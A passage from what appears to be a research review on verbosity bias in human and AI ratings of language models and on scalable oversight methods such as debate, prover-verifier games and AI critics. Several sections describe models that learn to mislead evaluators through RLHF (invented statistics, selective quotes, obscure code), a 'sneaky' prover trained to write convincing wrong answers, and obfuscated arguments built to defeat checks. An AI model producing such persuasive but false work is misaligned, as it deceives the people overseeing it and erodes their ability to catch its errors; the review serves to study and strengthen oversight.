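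LMArena responded in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. It released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for people to inspect and said it was changing its rules. It also said that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. Meta told The Verge that the model was optimised for chat and was one of several versions the company was trying out.

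Length and formatting seem to explain some of the experimental Llama 4 model's high ranking on Arena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the model fell from second place to fifth in the style-adjusted ranking. It also did worse when Arena adjusted for emojis and tone. Fifth is still a strong result, so either the model was good in other ways or the adjustment missed part of its appeal.

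When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SciArena, where answers are in plain text, it came 37th out of 38. But the public and experimental versions were different models, and Meta didn't explain in its announcement what it had changed, so we can't tell how much of the difference in ranking came from longer or livelier answers and how much from better ones.

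A company can also try several unreleased versions on the site before choosing one. Critics argued that this inflates scores, because the best of many versions may have won by luck. Arena's *Our response* estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. That answers the worry about luck well, but if a version wins because voters overrate its long answers, new votes from similar people won't remove its advantage.

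## What happens when models are trained on such ratings

Developers can train reward models on votes like Arena's, so a preference for longer answers can change what a model writes as well as where it ranks. Training can also strengthen the preference. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 56 times out of 100, a reward model that fits those choices scores the longer one higher every time. Training then keeps favouring longer answers unless something else outweighs that small difference in score.

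Reward models may also rely on length more than the ratings justify, because they can detect length easily but have trouble learning to recognise a sound argument from thousands of noisy choices. If better answers tend to be even slightly longer, a reward model can improve its predictions by favouring longer ones.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in three datasets, using small models that are now several generations old. The first dataset contained human ratings of answers to general questions. The second contained votes on answers at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The third contained dialogues in which an AI had deliberately written a better and a worse reply.

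| | Human ratings | Stack Exchange votes | AI-written dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

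To get the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. With the human ratings, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, or 2% of the overall gain. This share is rough because few answers after training were as short as those before it, so there was little to compare. When the researchers kept the model closer to its starting point, the share was 15%. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the maximum length, which may be why length explained less of their gain.

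The raters favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward model favored them strongly. It matched the human ratings 61.5% of the time, not much better than the 55.7% it could have achieved by always choosing the longer answer. Its confident errors nearly always favored the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. On the first set of questions, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. On the other two sets, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. The judges may simply have favored longer answers, but on two of the three sets, training for length did clearly better than picking the longest of eight answers from the original model, even though the trained model's answers were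 shorter. Rewarding length seems to have made the model more descriptive as well as wordier.

### Learning to convince raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training also makes wrong answers harder for people to reject, which would be worse than wasting their time with extra words. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

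The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' work was barely more accurate. The table compares the evaluators' mistakes before and after training.

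| | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | All judgments wrong, before | All judgments wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The evaluators were making an effort. They earned more for correct judgments, and in the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

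The evaluators' comments suggest that evidence helped convince them. Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case about academic journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also quoted real parts of the passage selectively, which could mislead even someone who checked the quotations. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

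The programs, by contrast, became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the number of details separately from these other changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from detail. It does show that training can raise the false positive rate even when people put in no less effort.

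### A dispute about the training

In 2026 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique titled *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran it, the trained reading model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then found problems in the code that could explain this.

The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. They could reward arguments that sounded right but couldn't check them. The model writing the arguments received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. Without that information, the model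 can't learn to answer correctly, so it can gain reward only by arguing more convincingly.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense, hard-to-read code.

Chandna and colleagues retrained the reading model in the one of the three settings that used a reward model based on Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but brought back the shortened and missing passages, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains most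 of the gain, but the newer model or its reasoning must explain why accuracy stopped falling.

They agree that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in real products trained on users' feedback and is a plausible risk for future models. But they object that the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, and that its numbers are probably much too high.

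In reply, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with limited time can't check a long text either. They pointed out that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentioned the choice. Wen and colleagues also defended the shortened passages, saying that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts.

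The critics are right that the experiment doesn't represent normal training on questions that can be checked. A developer who noticed that a model couldn't see most of the passage would fix the code. But nobody has overturned the finding that human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. This finding shows what can happen when a reward model can't tell right from wrong, which may be the usual situation once AI does work that no human can check.

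Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so it is also unclear how convincing the remaining errors are. Their retrained model was still wrong 28% of the time. If people accepted 70% of those wrong answers, as they did in the original experiment, they would approve about 20 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 35. Better training would then have helped a lot by making errors rarer, even though the remaining errors were no easier to catch.

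The programming result is probably the most reliable of the three, because its reward came from running real tests rather than from a reward model that wasn't given the passage. But nobody has checked how much the shortened problems affected the result.

### Automated judges and reward models in 2026

AI judges now do much of the comparing that human raters used to do, and they don't all treat length the same way. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The two answers were meant to be equally good, so an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

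| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are too close to zero to show a clear preference, but the other three judges tended to prefer padded answers. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer had been cut off before the end. All five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so even the two without a clear preference for padding could recognise when extra text was useful.

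*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compared AI judges with human preferences on questions that need a detailed answer, and GPT-4o looks less neutral there. It disagreed with people 419 times and chose the longer answer in 248 of those cases (59%). When Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout disagreed with people, they chose the longer answer 57% and 54% of the time, respectively. This is weaker evidence of bias than Soumik's test, because if people had mostly chosen the shorter answers, a judge that made mistakes at random would also have chosen the longer answer in most disagreements.

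These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Newer reward models may too, and attempts to remove length bias from reward models have sometimes gone too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. Each model had to score a correct solution above an incorrect one. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, and the correct ones had a concise version of about 171 words and a verbose version of about 477.

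| Reward model | Chose the correct solution when it was concise | Chose the correct solution when it was verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The old DeBERTa model scored 83.7% because it favored verbose solutions, and in this test the verbose solution happened to be the correct one. When the solutions were of similar length, its choices were no better than chance. The four newer models distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well, but all of them did worse when the correct solution was long. Their developers had chosen training data partly to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this created the opposite bias. Training against such a reward model could teach an AI to leave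 out steps that a person would need to check its work.

The chatbots themselves also vary in wordiness. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 of them 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as a question about the capital of Australia. They counted how many characters each reply ran beyond the shortest adequate answer. The typical excess was about ten times as large for the wordiest models as for the tersest. The test can't show how much of this difference came from training on ratings, but it does show that today's training methods don't make every chatbot equally wordy.

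### Comparing models as if their answers were equally long

A developer who uses a biased judge to decide between versions of a model may keep choosing the wordier one. In AlpacaEval, a popular automated test that had this problem, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the baseline model's own score ranged from 22.9% when they told it to be concise to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

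Their remedy resembles the style-adjusted rankings on Arena. They fit a regression to the judge's decisions:

log-odds of beating the baseline = model term + length term + instruction term

The instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder than others. The length term levels off as the gap in length grows, so going from twice to three times the baseline's length matters less than going from equal length to twice. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the chance of winning. This estimates how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long.

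With this correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the test's ranking of models and Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Arena's human voters favour length too, so the rankings probably came closer because the AI judge's bias was stronger than the voters', or because developers had learned to exploit the judge's bias.

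Developers could also try to exploit the correction by having a model give short answers to the questions it handles worst. The regression would then attribute some of those losses to length and raise the model's score to compensate. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by limiting how much the regression can attribute to length. The score still depends partly on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29% when the researchers changed only the answer length they asked for. Some of that change may be justified, since an answer can be too short to be useful.

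### Separating length from quality in the reward

Fixing the test doesn't change what the model learned. The simplest way to change the training is to subtract points for length, but when Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on two of their three datasets. They also tried removing pairs of answers until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. With the human ratings, this stopped the reward model from scoring answers higher for being longer, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

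Balancing worked much better on the Stack Exchange data. The model trained with the balanced reward wrote answers of 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and AI judges preferred them 57% of the time. On the dialogues, balancing only reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.67 to 0.62. A reward model can apparently avoid relying on length when the data contain something else to learn from, but not all data do.

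To keep length from affecting the reward, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model that gives each answer two scores. They trained it so that the sum of the scores would predict which answer raters preferred, while one score followed length as closely as possible and the other had no correlation with it. They then used only the second score to train the chatbot. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. For answers of a given length, the resulting chatbots also did better in AI-judged comparisons than those trained with a penalty for length.

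Like the style-adjusted rankings, this method can remove credit for real quality along with credit for length. This sort of correction can go too far, as it did in the newer reward models that marked down correct but verbose solutions.

Fein and colleagues' correction works on a reward model that has already been trained. They compare the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for verbose and concise versions of the same correct solutions. The average difference gives a direction that represents verbosity, and they subtract each answer's component in that direction before the model scores it. When the correct solution was verbose, the correction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5% but lowered the DeBERTa model's from 83.7% to 46.6%, which showed that the DeBERTa model had little ability to identify correct solutions without relying on verbosity.

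The side effects were small. Average accuracy on a broad test of reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, they chose a correct one 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%. So removing the bias made the reward models fairer to long answers but, at least in this test, only slightly better at picking correct ones.

### Training for solutions that people can check

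Even without a reward for length, training can produce answers that people struggle to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers, so raters' taste for detail played no part. The model's accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were right.

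Wen and colleagues found that a model trained directly on correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong than one trained on a stand-in for human approval. The two results are compatible because rewarding correctness encourages neither persuasion nor clarity.

To supply that reason, Kirchner and colleagues used a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. They wanted two properties. Completeness means that the prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a model like the prover could write, so the prover can't succeed just by being persuasive.

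Training takes place in rounds. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover then writes solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. It is rewarded most for correct solutions that convince the verifier when it is helpful, and for wrong solutions that do so when it is sneaky. In the next round, a new verifier also learns from these solutions, so it has to look for subtler mistakes.

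By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those the model wrote beforehand, and the model had become considerably better at maths. It was still less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model might avoid it by reasoning in any form and then writing a separate proof for people to check.

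The sneaky prover is less welcome because it is trained to write convincing wrong answers, though it could be useful for testing raters or training AI critics. Its early solutions contained obvious mistakes, while later ones were sound except for one small flaw, such as turning a phrase of the problem into the wrong equation. People seemed to get worse at spotting these flaws as training went on, but this result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers call flawed.

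The game depends on the gap in computing power between the two models. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that range, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were hard for people to follow. The game also needs problems with known answers, because both models learn from whether each solution is correct. Maths exercises have known answers, but research reports and long policy arguments, where raters most need help, usually don't.

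## Trials of AI help for human evaluators

When nobody knows the right answer in advance, developers can give raters an AI assistant to help them look for mistakes. The assistant might search the web, explain its own verdict, argue against another AI or write a critique. Each of these also gives raters more text that could mislead them.

### Ten versions of an AI fact-checker

Jain and colleagues tested how much of an AI assistant's work raters should see. Their AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence, picks out word-for-word quotes, explains what they show and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from AI answers. They took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of the AI's confidence.

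These verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, well above the figure for human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters. It therefore made sense to have people judge those sentences, and the researchers tested what help to give them, using ten groups of about 72 raters. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the fact-checker's output.

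The table shows how often individual raters judged the 280 hard sentences correctly. The last two columns split the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, even for raters who didn't see it.

| What raters saw | All hard sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
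| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(A caption in the paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the other two figures in that row. The 45% is likewise worked out from the rest of its row.)

Search results with quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. They helped when the AI was right and did not reduce accuracy when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they misjudged more than half of the sentences, compared with 38.5% for unaided raters. This over-reliance, or following the AI when it is wrong, cancelled out most of the benefit, so the overall average would have shown little benefit and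 hidden the harm.

The displays differed in both the kind and amount of information, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of amount. Still, the results don't closely follow length. One of the shortest displays, which gave only a verdict and a confidence score, also made raters significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. Search results alone took raters the longest to read and made little difference. The most useful display contained all of those search results plus the quotes. Raters seem to have over-relied on the AI when they saw its conclusion together with something that made it more convincing, whether a page of reasoning or a single percentage.

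The two opposing cases had twice as much text as the next longest display. Jain and colleagues suspect some raters gave up reading it, which would explain why it neither helped nor misled them.

Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. The bonus apparently made people work harder without making them more sceptical of the AI.

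### Combining ratings, and what practice changed

Jain and colleagues then combined the two kinds of rating by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using a majority vote of human raters for the rest. The AI alone judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly. The combined method judged 89.3% correctly with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw search results and quotes. The difference between the two groups of raters comes to about 38 sentences, all among the 280 hard ones.

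The quotes probably only partly account for those 38 sentences. The researchers had opened this round to earlier participants, and raters were improving with practice. In a later wave, unaided raters judged 74.1% of the hard sentences correctly, up from 67.3%, and seeing the quotes no longer made a significant difference. The combined method was then right 90.3% of the time with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the quotes. The researchers had also chosen the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which slightly inflates all the combined results.

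The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered the practised raters' accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. They had become good enough that following the AI introduced more errors than it corrected. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters and then leaves it in place could make experienced raters less accurate.

### Passages or explanations

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a much weaker model. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some workers saw ten passages from Wikipedia, some saw a one-paragraph explanation by GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false, and some saw both. Another group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

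| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | – |

The ten passages came to about 1,900 words. Among the people who had help, those who saw only GPT-3.5's explanation had the least to read and did worst on the claims it got wrong. They also saved a minute and a half per claim, which may be why explanations are tempting. Adding the passages gave people a way to catch the explanation's errors, but their accuracy on those claims rose only from 35% to 43%, which could be chance with 16 people in each group.

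The long passages made people more confident than an explanation alone did, both when their judgments were right and when they were wrong. Someone who looked only at confidence might have concluded that the passages were more misleading than the explanations.

When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in about 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. Self-contradiction is a useful clue, but evaluators can't count on it as models improve.

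Showing people explanations both for and against a claim protected them from GPT-3.5's mistakes but took away much of the benefit when it was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers. The explanation in favour repeated that ranking, and the one against put him fifth. Both sounded equally sure, so a reader with no source to consult could only guess which was correct.

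### Debate without a gain

In a debate, two AIs, often copies of one model, attack each other's arguments over several rounds before a person chooses between them. Supporters hope that training an AI to win debates would also train it to tell the truth. This depends on a condition that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) states as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Debate helps the judge only if the criticism exposes more errors than the extra argument hides.

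The first tests used arguments written by people, and the results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 crowd workers were given a story of about 5,000 words and had 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about it. They chose correctly more often when they also saw short extracts that a writer had picked to support each answer. Adding the writers' arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

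The arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, so the researchers added rebuttals in Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges could also decline to answer. With extracts alone, they chose the right answer 75% of the time and the wrong one 17% of the time. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72% of the time and wrong 21% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that the arguments helped. When the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to decline unless they were sure, the arguments didn't change how often judges were wrong.

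### Debate about a text the judge can't see

Michael and colleagues changed the task so that the judge couldn't read the story. The debaters could read it and reveal short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This is a harsh test of a single adviser, because an ordinary AI assistant usually has some reason for the answer it defends. But it shows what happens when a rater has to rely on one source that may be wrong.

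*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of task with AI debaters. Two newer trials did not use a hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 while the AI cited reference sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the debaters' only advantage was that they were more capable AI models.

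| Trial | Debaters | Judges' accuracy with one adviser | Judges' accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate beat the single adviser by about ten points in every case except GPT-4 in 2023, which quoted the story less than human debaters did and kept repeating the same quotes. GPT-4 also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges rejected those arguments more often than they accepted its arguments for right answers.

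Debate helps judges even when it gives them no more material than a single adviser does. In the trial with human debaters, a single adviser revealed 5.8% of the story on average, while two debaters revealed only 3.5%. The debate sessions were also shorter, yet their judges made fewer mistakes. In about half of the mistakes with a single adviser, the adviser hid the decisive passage and the judge failed to draw it out. An opposing debater would have had every reason to reveal it. Khan and colleagues limited every transcript to 900 words, whether it came from one adviser or two debaters, and debate still did better.

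Longer debates don't seem to help either, at least when the judge is also an AI. In Khan and colleagues' tests, extending debates to as many as six rounds didn't make AI judges more accurate, and the weakest judge became less accurate after the second round. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that AI judges were equally accurate after one round and after two.

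Khan and colleagues also tried showing judges only the debaters' quotes, without their arguments. AI judges became more accurate, because the arguments had helped the side that was wrong. The human judges in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment gained from extracts but not from arguments, and Jain and colleagues' raters gained from quotes but not from reasoning. Those raters were checking facts, while the other two experiments used the same kind of questions about stories, so the pattern isn't limited to one task. Extra text seems to help when it is evidence that the AI can select but can't write. The AI can still choose evidence that misleads, and the story experiments, with a hidden text and genuine quotes, are an unusually favourable case. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right.

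### How firm are the newer results?

In the COVID-19 trial, people gave their opinion before and after a debate or advice from a single adviser. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). When people were right at first and the adviser argued against them, about half switched to the wrong answer.

Confidence improved less than accuracy. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19 who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by about 20 points out of 100 with a single adviser and by 10 with debate. Rahman and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. It was 0.335 with a single adviser and 0.231 with debate. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25, so people's stated confidence was less accurate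 than that baseline with a single adviser and only slightly more accurate with debate.

Carro and colleagues recruited people so that about half of them started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Part of this gain could come from guessing, because someone who was talked out of a false belief and then guessed would be right 50% of the time. The percentages imply about 92 judges, and a group that size would score 57.6% or more by guessing about 9% of the time. The result is encouraging mainly because it agrees with the other trials.

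Judges who were more confident after these debates were more often right. Of all the judges who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right. Among those who were at least 85% confident, a little over a quarter of the total, 75% were right. Khan and colleagues' judges were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their judgments, and 94% of those judgments were right.

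All this depends on truth having some advantage in an argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations with a single AI and found that, among people who were unsure to begin with, the AI was equally persuasive when its claims were true and when they were false. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only among people who were already confident of the truth. An opponent might restore truth's advantage by pointing out errors, but only if the opponent can find them.

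### Arguments with too many steps to check

A debater could exploit this with what Beth Barnes called an obfuscated argument in a 2020 post about debate experiments. The debater breaks a false claim into a very large number of steps, each of which looks plausible. At least one step must be wrong, but nobody in the debate can tell which, perhaps not even the debater who wrote them, and checking a few steps is unlikely to find it. The opponent can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent would also say about a sound argument.

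Obfuscated arguments are a harder problem than padding, because a judge can ignore an irrelevant fact like the surface temperature of Venus, but the conclusion of an obfuscated argument depends on every step. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that debates could become too complex for a judge to follow, and hope that the judge would then at least stay unsure. Their results give little reason for confidence about this, since judges who were more than 90% sure of an answer were consistently overconfident.

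Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a solution in 2025, which Carro and colleagues list among the theoretical work on debate. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into steps. The other, the estimator, says how likely each step is to be true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a step and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover breaks that step down in the same way, and the process repeats until what remains is small enough for a person to judge.

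Suppose the prover offers 100 steps, one of them false, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. To rescue it, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are too low. But a prover who doesn't know which step is false can't be sure of choosing one that will hold up when checked. The estimator can therefore defeat the argument without finding the false step, and the person has to read only one small step.

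The drawback is that a sound argument with 100 steps would also come out at 37% if the estimator gave each step 99%. The prover could object to any one of those estimates, but each is off by only one percentage point. The method's guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions change little when the estimates are slightly wrong. Many good arguments meet this condition because they have several independent lines of support, but a long proof in which every step has to hold does not.

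### AI critics

A simpler kind of help is an AI that looks for faults in another AI's work. CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in 2024, is a model trained to write critiques of computer code. The human reviewer decides whether the problems it reports are real. OpenAI's researchers could adjust the length of its critiques. Longer critiques included more of the real bugs but also more bugs that didn't exist.

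The best length for a critique depends on how much of it the reviewer can check. Suppose a program has five bugs. A short critique reports three of them and nothing else, while a long one reports all five along with five imaginary bugs. A reviewer with time to investigate all ten reports should prefer the long critique. A reviewer who can investigate only three, picked at random, will confirm three bugs with the short critique but an average of one and a half with the long one.

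A long list of faults in a critique may lead a reviewer to reject good work or send it back for repairs it doesn't need, whereas padding in an answer may lead a rater to accept wrong work. A developer who measured only the share of real bugs caught would miss the needless rejections and repairs, and might conclude that the longest critiques were the best.

People who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. The reviewers seem to have helped mostly by removing false alarms.

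It isn't clear whether critics will keep up with the models they criticise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. It also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it oversaw, debate had the highest success rate, but in every game the overseer succeeded less often as the other AI became stronger.

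## Rating protocols and interfaces that limit the effect

Developers can also change the rating task itself by altering what raters see, what they have to do, or how much effort it takes to check an answer. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from related problems, such as checking summaries or solving mazes with an AI's help. The ideal test would instead vary the amount of detail in AI answers and count how many wrong answers raters still accept.

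### Changing what raters see

Giving both models the same word limit can keep raters from favouring the longer answer, but the evidence for this is indirect and comes from research on persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to short, slow replies, it changed opinions less but still made far more claims than the debaters. A word limit therefore doesn't stop a model from packing in claims, and it can remove useful material. Zhao and colleagues had four researchers compare SciArena with commercial tools that write long reports. The researchers found that the longer reports sometimes contained more useful information for exploratory questions.

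Showing the supporting quotation beside each citation saves raters from searching through a long source. Quotes improved new raters' accuracy in the Google DeepMind trial, where each sentence needed its own web search, but they may help less when every claim comes from one document. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) asked raters to check statements from summaries of science-fiction stories about 5,000 words long, after making half of the statements false. Raters judged 93% correctly with no help and 92% when the display highlighted relevant passages, even if a person had picked them. With software-picked highlights, the median time for each of the first five statements fell from 116 seconds to 85. But raters soon knew the story well enough not to need the highlights, and over all the statements they were slightly slower with them than without.

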